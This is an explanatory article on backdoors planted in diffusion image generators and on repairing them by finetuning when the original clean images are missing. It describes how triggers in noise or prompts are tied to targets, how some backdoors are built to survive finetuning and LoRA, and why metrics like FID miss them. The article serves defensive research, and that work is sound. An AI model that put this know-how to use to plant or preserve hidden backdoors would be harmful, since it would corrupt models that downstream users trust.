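# Removing backdoors from image generators when the original clean images are unavailable

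## How image generators are backdoored and what a repair must achieve

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a written description called a prompt. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the network's output when a trigger is present and leaves its other outputs nearly unchanged. The trigger can be a word, a single odd character or a pattern in the random noise from which the picture develops. The result, called the target, can be anything from a small patch in one corner to an entirely different image. Attackers plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, the training procedure or the finished weights (the numbers a network learns), and then pass the model on.

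Attackers can count on people using their models, because training a large generator from scratch costs more than most companies or hobbyists can afford. These users usually download a published model and finetune it, which means training it a little further on their own images. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) assumes a user who downloads a model, measures the quality of its images and accepts it if the figures match the publisher's. A well-made backdoor passes this check because the check never includes the trigger. The backdoor can also harm other systems trained on the generator's images. In an example from *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a generator draws speed limit signs when prompted for a stop sign, and someone uses those pictures, without looking at them, to train software that recognises traffic signs.

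The obvious repair is to finetune the model on the original, unpoisoned images until the trigger loses its effect. Whoever discovers the backdoor rarely has those images, so researchers have proposed substitutes since 2023. To judge them, readers need to know roughly how a generator turns noise into a picture, because both the attacks and the repairs act on the steps in between.

### From noise to picture

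Most of the research on these backdoors concerns diffusion models, which make images by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the standard version. Training starts from a real image $x_0$ and ruins it by degrees. At step $t$ out of $T$ (they used $T = 1000$) the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

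Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of the same size as the image, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. As it falls, $x_t$ goes from almost all picture to almost all noise.

The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$ for its weights $\theta$, receives the noisy image and the step number and estimates the noise. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over random images, steps and noise samples:

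$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

Anyone who knows $x_t$ and $\epsilon$ can solve the first formula for $x_0$, so *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats predicting the noise and predicting the clean image as mathematically equivalent. A repair can therefore compare two noise predictions for the same noisy input, which takes far less computation than comparing finished pictures.

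Generation runs the other way. The software draws pure noise $x_T$, obtains the network's noise estimate, subtracts a scaled part of it, adds back a little fresh noise and repeats:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the per-step factor whose running product is $\bar\alpha_t$, $z$ is the fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ is the size of that noise. The last step produces the image, $x_0$. Other generation procedures, called samplers, produce a good image in perhaps 50 steps instead of 1000. A basic model like this takes no prompt, only the starting noise, so the first attacks on diffusion models used triggers hidden in that noise.

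Guiding image generation with text requires additional components. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, the openly published family of models used in most backdoor experiments. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and converts a latent back into pixels at the end. The denoising network, a U-Net, operates on the latent. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), which the denoising network also takes as input. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still describes a typical Stable Diffusion model by the same three parts.

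The prompt enters the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. Each position in the latent supplies a query vector, and each token supplies a key vector and a value vector. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they combine as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each position matches each token, the softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to 1, and each position then receives the weighted average of the token values. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the weights as a soft alignment between the parts of the prompt and the regions of the image. Laid out over the picture, the weights for one token form its cross-attention map. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), the maps for "cat" and "bird" each cover the place where that animal appears. A trigger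 word is a token like any other and has a map of its own, which gives a defender a second thing to inspect and correct besides the noise prediction.

### What counts as a backdoor

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, give a definition in two conditions. Let $f_\theta$ be the clean model, $f_{\theta'}$ the backdoored one, $s$ an ordinary prompt and $s \oplus \rho$ the same prompt with the trigger $\rho$ added. If $m$ is the attacker's content, the attack succeeds when

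$$P\big(m \in f_{\theta'}(s \oplus \rho)\big) \approx 1 \quad\text{while}\quad \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(s), f_{\theta'}(s)\big) < \delta$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two outputs and $\delta$ is small. Triggered inputs yield the target, and all other inputs yield about what the clean model would have produced. Chou and colleagues have names for the same pair, "high specificity" and "high utility".

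The second condition hides the backdoor, but it also helps the defender. If it holds, the backdoored model still behaves like the clean model $f_\theta$ on every prompt without the trigger. A defender who downloaded a poisoned model cannot check this directly, because they do not have $f_\theta$. They still have good reason to assume that the condition holds, since careless work by the attacker would give the backdoor away.

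### Triggers and targets

A noise trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), an early defence, gives the example of a backdoored model that makes ordinary images from ordinary noise but makes a picture of a pink hat when a white square is stamped in the bottom right corner of the noise. The trigger moves the average of the starting noise away from zero, and the backdoored network has learned to carry that shift from step to step until it produces the target image.

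A text trigger is part of the prompt. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, used a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter but has a different character code. They suggest that an attacker could offer a prompt-improvement tool that secretly inserts the character. A trigger can also be an ordinary phrase that a user might type unknowingly, such as "beautiful cat" in one of the examples from Wang and colleagues.

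Anyone who can submit a prompt can set off a text trigger, but a noise trigger requires control over the random numbers at the start, which the operator's software normally draws on a hosted service. The two kinds of trigger also need different repairs. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues point out that Elijah, which looks for a pattern in the noise, is of limited use against text triggers.

Targets come in four main types. The simplest is a fixed image. A face generator that Chou and colleagues backdoored produced the same cat picture whenever the noise contained a pattern shaped like eyeglasses. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the other three. A patch target puts a preset block of pixels into an otherwise normal picture. An object target swaps one thing for another, so that a triggered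 prompt about a dog sitting in an upturned umbrella yields a cat in an umbrella. A style target changes the look of the whole image; in tests by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, triggered prompts produced black-and-white images.

Some of these types are easier to notice than others. A backdoor that produces a fixed image gives the same output every time the trigger appears, and An and colleagues base their detector partly on that sameness. A backdoor that produces a cat when the prompt asks for a dog is harder to notice, because the pictures all differ and each looks like an ordinary image generator mistake.

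### Where a backdoor can sit

A text-to-image system has several parts, and a backdoor in any one of them can compromise its output. Struppek and colleagues altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. When the backdoor is triggered, the denoising network works normally but receives an encoding that doesn't match the prompt. Replacing the encoder with a trusted copy should remove this kind of backdoor, if the defender knows that the encoder is at fault.

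Most of the other attacks change the denoising network, sometimes only a small part of it. Wang and colleagues changed only the weights that produce the keys and values in cross-attention, which are about 2.2 per cent of the model's parameters.

The third place for a backdoor is an add-on such as ControlNet, a separate module that lets a user guide the picture with a sketch, an edge map or a pose in addition to the prompt. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) put the backdoor in ControlNet and used a small logo in the guiding image as the trigger, so the noise and the prompt contain nothing unusual and the base model is clean. They counted more than 1,100 versions of ControlNet on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site where anyone can upload one with little or no verification. Inspecting or retraining only the base model would neither reveal nor remove this backdoor.

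### The attacks that defenders test against

Backdoors in image generators are older than diffusion models. In *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021), Rawat, Levacher and Sinn studied several ways to backdoor generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of generator that makes an image in a single pass, and proposed defences. Their attacks do not carry over directly to diffusion models, because a GAN has no chain of denoising steps to corrupt.

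For diffusion models, most papers on repair draw their test cases from the same small set:

- BadDiffusion, by Chou and colleagues, ties a pattern in the starting noise to one fixed image.
- TrojDiff, by Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, also uses noise triggers, and its target is a familiar class of image, an unfamiliar class or a single picture.
- VillanDiffusion, from *VillanDiffusion* (2023), extends the noise-trigger attack to more kinds of diffusion model and more samplers.
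- BadT2I, by Zhai and colleagues, links a text trigger to a patch, an object swap or a style through the denoising network.
- Rickrolling, by Struppek and colleagues, works through the text encoder alone.
- EvilEdit, by Wang and colleagues, edits cross-attention weights so that one phrase produces what another should.
- The personalisation attack, from *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (2023), misuses the methods by which people teach a generator a new concept from a handful of images.

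The noise-trigger attacks work under different conditions. According to An and colleagues, TrojDiff works only if someone switches the software to a separate generation procedure. This narrows the threat considerably, because an attacker who can do that already has a good deal of control. BadDiffusion depends on the sampler. *VillanDiffusion* reports tests with four samplers in which BadDiffusion-style training produced triggered images far from the target, with a mean squared error between 0.13 and 0.24, while its own version stayed below 0.001. So a defender who tries a suspected trigger with one sampler and sees no effect can't conclude that the model is safe with another.

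### Judging a repair

A defender who finds a backdoor can always discard the model, but An and colleagues point out that this also discards everything useful it has learned. Their two goals for a repair are to remove the triggered behaviour and preserve the model's normal quality. Either goal is easy to meet alone, because making the model output grey squares for every prompt would disable the backdoor, and leaving the model unchanged would preserve its quality. A report of a successful repair therefore needs at least two measurements, one for each goal, and all the commonly used metrics miss some failures.

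Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target; after a repair it should be low. The measure comes from image classifiers, where a backdoor changes the predicted label and successes are easy to count. Generators have no labels, and Struppek and colleagues argued for this reason that a success rate cannot easily describe a poisoned generator, whose behaviour has "a more qualitative character". Researchers who report one have to decide what counts as a success. Lapid and Dubin, whose targets were sexually explicit images, counted an output if a classifier gave it more than a 0.7 probability of being explicit and its similarity to a reference image also exceeded 0.7, so their rate depends on both thresholds. Some of their results are erratic. For faces generated with Stable Diffusion 2, the success rate was 98 per cent when 1 per cent of the training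 data was poisoned, 74 per cent at 5 per cent and 92 per cent at 10 per cent. More poison should not weaken a backdoor, so swings this large probably reflect the training run and the 100 test images more than the attack.

When the target is one fixed picture, the mean squared error between the output and that picture also measures the attack's success, without needing a threshold. Both the error and the success rate require the tester to know the trigger and the target, as in a laboratory where the tester planted them. A falling success rate shows only that the target has gone, not that a sensible picture has replaced it.

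Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues define removal accuracy as the share of triggered prompts that give a clean image after the repair. They had people judge whether the patch or the style was still there, which avoids arbitrary thresholds but is slow, and they used 100 prompts. With that sample size, a score of 0.93 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.86 to 0.97, so small differences between methods mean little. Even after a perfect score, the trigger could still work about 3% of the time. That may be tolerable for a backdoor that inserts a logo, but not for one that produces illegal images.

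The most common measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes two sets of images through a trained classifier (the Inception network), summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features, and computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID means that the generated set resembles the comparison set more closely. The score depends heavily on the comparison set. Ho and colleagues measured the same model at 3.17 against its training images and at 5.24 against held-out test images. FID scores from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, but comparing scores before and after a repair is informative if everything else stays the same.

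FID cannot reveal a backdoor, because testers compute it on untriggered outputs, which an attacker takes care to preserve. In one of the sampler tests in *VillanDiffusion*, the model whose backdoor mostly failed had an FID of 9.06, while the model whose backdoor worked almost perfectly had a slightly better FID of 8.75. FID also requires a set of real images for comparison. A public collection is enough for a general-purpose generator, but the defender may have no suitable images for a model trained on private data.

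CLIP-IQA rates a single image without a comparison set. It uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, to measure whether the picture is closer to a description of a good photograph or of a bad one. A backdoored picture can still be a good photograph, so a high CLIP-IQA score is no evidence of a repair. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found that their style-backdoored model scored higher before any repair (0.7016) than after finetuning on the original images (0.6374), although the finetuning had removed the imposed style from 81 per cent of the triggered prompts. The drop may reflect real damage to the pictures.

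None of these measures shows whether the repaired model, given a triggered prompt, now generates what the clean model would have generated. A picture can be free of the target and look good but still have little to do with the prompt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues could check this because they had planted the backdoor themselves and still had pictures the model generated before the poisoning, which someone who has downloaded a poisoned model would not have.

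## What finetuning on clean images does and does not remove

The original images show a defender what the triggered prompts should have produced, a reference that the usual metrics lack. Suppose an attacker took a few thousand captioned photographs, added a trigger to each caption and pasted a logo into each photograph. The photographs without the logo are the correct outputs for those captions. They come from outside the model, so the attacker's changes to the weights can't distort them. The defender also doesn't need to know whether the trigger produces a logo, a cat or a black-and-white picture, because training the model towards the correct image moves it away from all of these.

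The defender can use the same images to test whether the trigger still works. This involves setting some of them aside, adding noise to them and computing the network's noise-prediction error with and without the trigger in the caption. If the trigger no longer has an effect, the two errors will match. The comparison requires a good number of images because each photograph is only one of many correct pictures for its caption, but it doesn't require a threshold, knowledge of the target or human judges.

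Defenders of image classifiers have long used a similar repair. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes retraining a classifier on inputs that contain the trigger but carry the correct label. If the correct labels are missing, a person can usually restore them by looking at the inputs. The correct output of a generator is a whole image, which nobody can restore by looking at the input, so the original images matter much more.

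### With the trigger or without it

"Finetuning on clean data" can mean either of two procedures, and people often confuse them. In finetune reversal, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues define it, the defender trains on original images paired with prompts that contain the trigger. In clean finetuning the prompts do not contain it. If $x_t$ is a noisy version of the original image for prompt $s$, and $\rho$ is the trigger, the two losses are

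$$\text{reversal: } \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, s \oplus \rho) \rVert^2 \qquad \text{clean: } \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, s) \rVert^2$$

The images can be identical and only the text different, so a defender who has every original image but doesn't know the trigger can only do clean finetuning.

People also finetune on clean images without trying to remove a backdoor, for example when a shop adapts a downloaded model to its own product photographs. Attackers want their backdoors to survive this, so most of the measurements come from researchers who are proposing an attack and have an interest in showing that the backdoor lasts.

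### A model with two weights

A toy model makes the difference plain. Let the output be

$$y = a \cdot \text{content} + b \cdot \text{trigger}$$

where each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The backdoored model starts with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$. An ordinary prompt has content but no trigger and gives 1, which is correct. Adding the trigger gives 6, and it should still give 1.

Training reduces half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$, by plain gradient descent. With step size $\eta$, each weight changes in proportion to the error and to its own input:

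$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,(y-1)\cdot\text{content}, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta\,(y-1)\cdot\text{trigger}$$

In clean finetuning the trigger input is always 0, so the second update is always 0 and $b$ stays at 5 however long training lasts. The error on ordinary prompts is 0 from the start, so the training loss is 0 throughout even though the backdoor remains.

Suppose the defender trains on triggered examples alone. Both inputs are now 1 and the first error is 5. The two weights receive the same update at every step, so they fall by equal amounts until $a + b = 1$, at $a = -1.5$ and $b = 2.5$. The triggered prompt now gives the right answer, but an ordinary prompt gives −1.5. The error on triggered examples depends only on the sum of the weights, so half of the correction is applied to $a$, which was already right.

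A mixture of ordinary and triggered examples imposes two conditions, $a = 1$ and $a + b = 1$, so $b = 0$.

| Training examples | $a$ | $b$ | Output for an ordinary prompt | Output for a triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (backdoored model) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Ordinary only | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Triggered only | −1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With equal shares in the mixture and small steps, $a$ first drops to about −0.4, while $b$ is still about 2.7, and then climbs back to 1. A defender who stopped when $a$ was lowest would have a model that is worse on ordinary prompts than before the repair and still wrong on triggered prompts.

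### Shared weights and weight decay

Real networks have no weight that responds to the trigger alone. The trigger token passes through the same text encoder and the same cross-attention matrices as every other token, so training on ordinary prompts can change what the trigger does. For a single linear layer the size of the change is easy to write down. One step on an ordinary input $x$, with output error $e$, changes the layer's response to a trigger input $v$ by

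$$-\eta\, e\,(x \cdot v)$$

The product $x \cdot v$ measures how much the two inputs overlap. In the two-weight model the overlap is zero, so finetuning does not affect the backdoor. In a real network the overlap is rarely exactly zero, and the effect grows with the number of steps, the step size, the error on the new data and the overlap. This is only a rough guide to a deep network, but it suggests why measurements of clean finetuning could differ so much. The expression does not include the attacker's target, so any effect of clean finetuning on the backdoor is incidental.

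The other difference is weight decay, which many training programs use to shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever the data. Training on ordinary examples keeps restoring the useful weights but not $b$, so in principle the backdoor fades. In practice it fades very slowly. *Beyond the False Trade-off* (2026), which trains the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5, uses a step size of at most $10^{-5}$ and a decay setting of 0.01. At that maximum step size, decay in the standard AdamW optimiser multiplies each weight by $1 - 10^{-7}$ per step. After 10,000 steps, $b$ would have gone from 5 to 4.995, and halving it would take about 7 million steps.

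### Results with the trigger in the prompt

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used finetune reversal as a baseline for their own method. They planted two BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4, one that adds a patch to the top left corner of the picture and one that makes the picture black and white. They used 10,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, a public collection. After 200 epochs of finetune reversal against the patch backdoor, 97 of 100 triggered prompts gave a clean picture, compared with 81 for the style backdoor.

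The patch model's CLIP-IQA quality score rose from 0.6496 to 0.6735. Removing a stray patch should raise a picture's score by itself, so the increase is weak evidence that finetuning did not damage the rest of the picture.

The best variants of the researchers' own method, which learns from the backdoored model's clean behaviour and needs no original images, scored higher than finetuning on clean images. They reached 100 per cent on the patch, compared with 97 for finetuning, and 93 per cent on the style, compared with 81. With 100 prompts, the difference on the patch could easily be chance, but the difference on the style probably is not. Finetuning on clean images therefore shouldn't be treated as the best possible repair, because a model may not fully learn the correct answers in a given amount of training. The researchers attribute their method's lower scores on the style backdoor to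 the fact that a style affects every part of the picture.

The two-weight model raises a further doubt about this baseline. As they describe it, finetune reversal uses only triggered prompts, which is the case that ended at $a = -1.5$. The damage may be much smaller in a large network, which has many more ways to separate the trigger from the content. Their main results give a single quality score for each repair, with no separate score for ordinary prompts, so they don't show how much damage those prompts suffer.

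Zhai and colleagues had already tried something close to the mixture in 2023. They began with a model that drew a small landscape in the corner of the picture when the prompt started with the trigger. They finetuned it on clean image–caption pairs, inserting the trigger into each caption with a probability of 0.2 or 0.5 and leaving the images unchanged. When they put the trigger at the start of the caption, the backdoor quickly stopped working, and the corner differed from the landscape as much as it did in an unpoisoned model's pictures. When they put the trigger at a random place in the caption, the backdoor weakened only slowly.

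A text encoder gives each token a vector that depends on its position and neighbours, so a trigger in the middle of a caption is a somewhat different input from the same trigger at the start. This plausibly explains why training with the trigger in one position only partly corrects the model's response to it in the other. Zhai and colleagues concluded that a defender should try to recover both the trigger and its position.

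The researchers finetuned on images from LAION-Aesthetics, a large public collection of captioned web images that they had also used to plant the backdoor. Almost any clean image would seem to work against a backdoor that adds a patch, because every image without the patch trains the model not to add one in response to the trigger. The researchers did not repeat the test with backdoors whose target is an object or a style.

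Some newer backdoors would make it harder to choose captions. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, Hydra, whose triggers work only next to a particular concept. In one example, the trigger turns sunglasses into a sandwich. The attack also trains the model on normal images paired with prompts that contain the trigger in other contexts, so that the trigger has little effect there. A defender who inserted this trigger into random captions would find almost no error to correct, because the model already draws those pictures properly. The reversal would need captions that mention sunglasses.

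### Results without the trigger

An and colleagues report the clearest failure of clean finetuning. They took models with a BadDiffusion noise trigger and finetuned them on 10 per cent of the real training data, but the attack success rate stayed close to 100 per cent. The result was the same for all three combinations of trigger and target they tested, including a stop-sign pattern that produced a picture of a hat. Their full method, which trains against a reconstructed trigger, brought the rate to zero within five epochs.

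Both the data and the trigger made finetuning unlikely to remove the backdoor. The model had already trained on the data the images came from, so its errors contained little new information. Ordinary starting noise averages zero at every pixel, so its overlap with a fixed pattern also averages zero. The experiment is therefore close to the two-weight model, and its result is weaker evidence about text triggers, whose tokens share more of the network with ordinary prompts.

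Zhai and colleagues did test a text trigger. In the same series of experiments, they finetuned the landscape-patch model for 10,000 steps with no trigger in the captions. The mean squared error between the corner of the picture and the landscape was still only 0.068, which they regard as low. We can't tell from this average how many pictures still had a recognisable patch, but the error was well below what they measured after training with the trigger in its original place.

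Owners who watermark their own models rely on the same persistence. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023) trains a text-to-image model to produce a preset image in response to a rare identifier, so that its owner can later recognise it. After finetuning with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures, the identifier still produced the watermark image, though in altered form. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, which show that the watermark can survive finetuning but not how often it does.

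The widest comparison is in *Trigger without Trace* (2025), which proposes IBA, an attack that uses a sentence structure as its trigger. The paper tests the same clean finetuning against five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The finetuning changed only the text encoder and ran for up to 500 steps on captioned COCO images in batches of 16. The paper evaluates four backdoored models per attack with 100 prompts each, so the percentages have a margin of error of up to about five points.

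| Attack | ASR before | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 97.25% | 96.25% | 94.50% | 93.75% |
| IBA | 97.50% | 96.25% | 89.50% | 85.50% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.50% | 98.50% | 96.00% | 71.25% |
| EvilEdit | 75.75% | 65.75% | 34.75% | 12.25% |
| BadT2I | 65.50% | 64.00% | 12.00% | 12.00% |

Finetuning changed only the text encoder, yet the backdoors located there, Rickrolling and IBA, survived best. EvilEdit and BadT2I, which sit in the denoising network, nearly stopped working even though finetuning did not change that network.

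The likely reason is that the backdoor in the denoising network responds to the particular vectors that the encoder produces for the trigger, and finetuning shifts those vectors so that they no longer match. The altered weights in the denoising network remain, so anyone who put the original text encoder back would restore the backdoor in full. A falling success rate in this test therefore does not prove that the backdoor has been removed. The remaining 12 per cent could be what is left of the backdoor, or it could be the rate at which the scoring method misclassifies ordinary pictures as the target. The paper gives no success rate for the clean model, so we cannot tell which.

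The BadT2I row also seems to contradict Zhai and colleagues, whose backdoor outlasted 10,000 steps. Here most of the effect disappeared within 100. The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

- Zhai and colleagues' method trains the denoising network and keeps the text encoder fixed. *Trigger without Trace* trained the encoder, which changes how every prompt reaches the rest of the model.
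- They finetuned on the same collection that they had used to plant the backdoor, so the data held little that was new to the model. COCO was a change of material.
- Their backdoor inserted a patch, which had succeeded up to 98.8 per cent of the time in their own tests. The BadT2I models in the later comparison began at 65.5 per cent and had less to lose.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know which matters most. Step counts alone are a poor guide because how far each step moves the weights depends on the step size.

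The effect of clean finetuning also depends on the model, at least in speech recognition. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports tests of a backdoor activated by a particular speaker's voice. Finetuning on a collection of clean parliamentary recordings cut the backdoor's success rate to at most 2.3 per cent in Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser. In Qwen2.5-3B, a larger multimodal model, the same collection lowered the average success rate only from 46.5 to 32.5 per cent. Every clean recording contains somebody's voice, so the overlap with the trigger is probably large. That would help explain the result for Whisper, but not why the backdoor persisted in Qwen2.5-3B.

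Attackers can also design backdoors to survive finetuning. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports a success rate above 90 per cent throughout clean finetuning, and Hydra trains the text encoder and the denoising network together partly for this reason. With 50 concept pairs in Stable Diffusion v1.5, Hydra's success rate was 98.8 per cent before any further training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that downstream finetuning gradually reduced this rate while ordinary prompts continued to work. They plot the decline but give no values.

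In a harsher test, Hydra was planted first and five other attacks were then applied to the same model, one after another. Human judges still counted 89.2 per cent of Hydra's triggered pictures as successes. The later attacks had their own targets, so this was not clean finetuning, but it shows how much further modification a backdoor can withstand.

In the finetuning test, the decline was smaller with LoRA than with training of the whole model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the cheap method by which many hobbyists customise generators. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition made of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

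$$W' = W + BA$$

LoRA finetuning leaves the backdoored weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it. For a 768 by 768 matrix at rank 16, a common setting, the addition has about 24,600 trainable numbers, compared with 590,000 in $W$, so it has less capacity to disturb the backdoor by accident. If a user later detaches the LoRA module, as people routinely do when they switch styles, the model returns to exactly the weights the attacker published.

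## Why the original images are rarely available and what a defender has instead

Finetune reversal needs both the trigger and unpoisoned images. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call the method largely impractical because defenders typically don't have those images. They don't give examples of this problem, though some are easy to find.

"Original images" can mean the developer's training set, which may contain billions of pictures, or the much smaller set of pictures that the attacker altered to plant the backdoor. The unaltered versions of that smaller set would be ideal for a repair, but usually only the attacker knows which pictures they were. Some attacks, such as EvilEdit, change the weights directly and need no training data (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Sentinel*), so only the developer's training set could help there.

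### From the trainer to the user

Suppose a company trains an image generator and publishes the weights. The company has the training images and the records of the training run. An attacker downloads the weights, plants a backdoor and uploads the result under a new name. People who download this version get the weights and a description page, while the attacker keeps the altered images and knows the trigger.

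A service provider then downloads the model, finetunes it on its own images and sells access. Wang, Gu and colleagues build their study around this scenario, and An and colleagues describe a start-up in the same position. The provider has the weights, its finetuning images and, if it keeps logs, its customers' prompts. Without the trigger, it can use its images only for clean finetuning, which the backdoor already survived when the provider adapted the model.

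A customer who asks for a dog and gets a cat has one suspicious prompt but not the model's weights. The provider probably has the same prompt in its logs, but somebody has to notice it among a great many ordinary ones. An outside auditor may see even less of the model, although Wang, Gu and colleagues propose giving auditors the noise predictions recorded during generation. Someone who runs the model on their own computer is the best-placed defender because they have both the weights and the prompt, but they still lack the original images.

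### What developers publish

Developers could help defenders by releasing their training images, but recent releases of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) consist mainly of weights and software. The release notes for HiDream's O1-Image, published in May (HiDream, 2026), list the full weights, weights for a distilled version that needs fewer steps per picture, a tool that improves prompts and a technical report. A technical report may describe the training images, but a defender can't finetune a model on that description. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) offers a base model for finetuning, a faster distilled model and several compressed builds. MiniMax's model card for its H3 image model has sections on architecture, installation and licensing but none on training data.

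Companies that develop models often do not disclose their training data, as Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. Their findings suggest that legal risk is one reason. They examined a random 0.1 per cent of DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images, and found images of credit cards, passports and birth certificates. They estimate that the whole collection contains at least 136,000 images of CVs and similar documents belonging to people they could identify online. A company that published its exact training set could face legal claims over such images, and the researchers acknowledge that audits like theirs may make developers more secretive.

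### Datasets made of links

Some older models have better documentation. Stable Diffusion v1.4, for example, was trained on part of the LAION-5B dataset. But LAION-5B and CommonPool contain only web addresses and captions, not the images themselves. Anyone who wants the images has to download each one from the site that hosts it.

Many of the image links no longer work. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their CommonPool sample in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links failed, and about a fifth of those failures occurred because the site refused access. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger download from DataComp, in which 76.1 per cent of the 372 million links tried by 3 April 2026 returned a file. Only 39.6 per cent of the links gave a usable image, but most of the further loss came from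 excluding images less than 256 pixels on the shorter side.

The missing quarter is a smaller obstacle than making sure the surviving pictures are the right ones. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used only 10,000 pictures for finetune reversal, far fewer than three quarters of a web-scale dataset. But a site's owner, or whoever takes over an expired web address, can put a different image at the same link. CommonPool's download script also blurs faces unless the user switches this off, so a defender may train on blurred faces when the developer did not. The captions may differ too. Oh and colleagues describe long machine-written captions as standard for training image generators, and a list of links with the original web captions doesn't include these. Their own release has new captions for about 490 million images but doesn't include the images.

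A dataset can also disappear. On 19 December 2023, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day and urged anyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect material (LAION, 2024). In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researcher, and filtered out tens of millions more as a precaution. The withdrawal was right, but for eight months a defender with a backdoored Stable Diffusion model had no official source for the original images.

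The cleaned version of LAION-5B contains no new links, so a defender can now use it to recover some of the original material. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used it for a different purpose, to collect 10,000 natural images with captions after the original release was no longer available. The only check was that each link responded, which would not reveal a swapped picture. A defender can do better by comparing each file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one LAION computed in early 2023. A match shows that the picture has not changed since then, but not that it was harmless in the first place.

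### Private images and unofficial copies

When an attacker poisons a model that a company finetuned on private pictures, a defender cannot get the originals from a public dataset. The literature describes such attacks only hypothetically, so nobody knows how common they are. Even a company willing to share the pictures may not be allowed to. Under Oregon's privacy law, as Hong and colleagues summarise it, a company may process personal data only for purposes it has disclosed, and those are unlikely to include repairing somebody else's model.

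With community uploads, the defender may not know whom to ask for the original images. A search on Hugging Face returns more than 90,000 text-to-image models, according to KDnuggets' *Best Free Image Generators on Hugging Face Right Now!* (2026), and the person who uploaded a model may not have trained it. For example, one copy of HiDream's distilled model is hosted under another account but keeps the developer's first-person announcement ("We've open-sourced"), so a reader could easily mistake it for the official one. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with this copy. When an official version exists, the defender can compare the hashes of the two weight files to determine whether they are identical. This doesn't work for a model or adapter that a hobbyist finetuned and published only once, because there is no other copy to compare it with.

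### Public images as a substitute

A defender without the originals can still download a public image collection. CommonCatalog, from *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), and *Public Domain 12M* (2024) store the images themselves rather than links that can go dead. Each has more than 12 million images, which is ample for finetuning.

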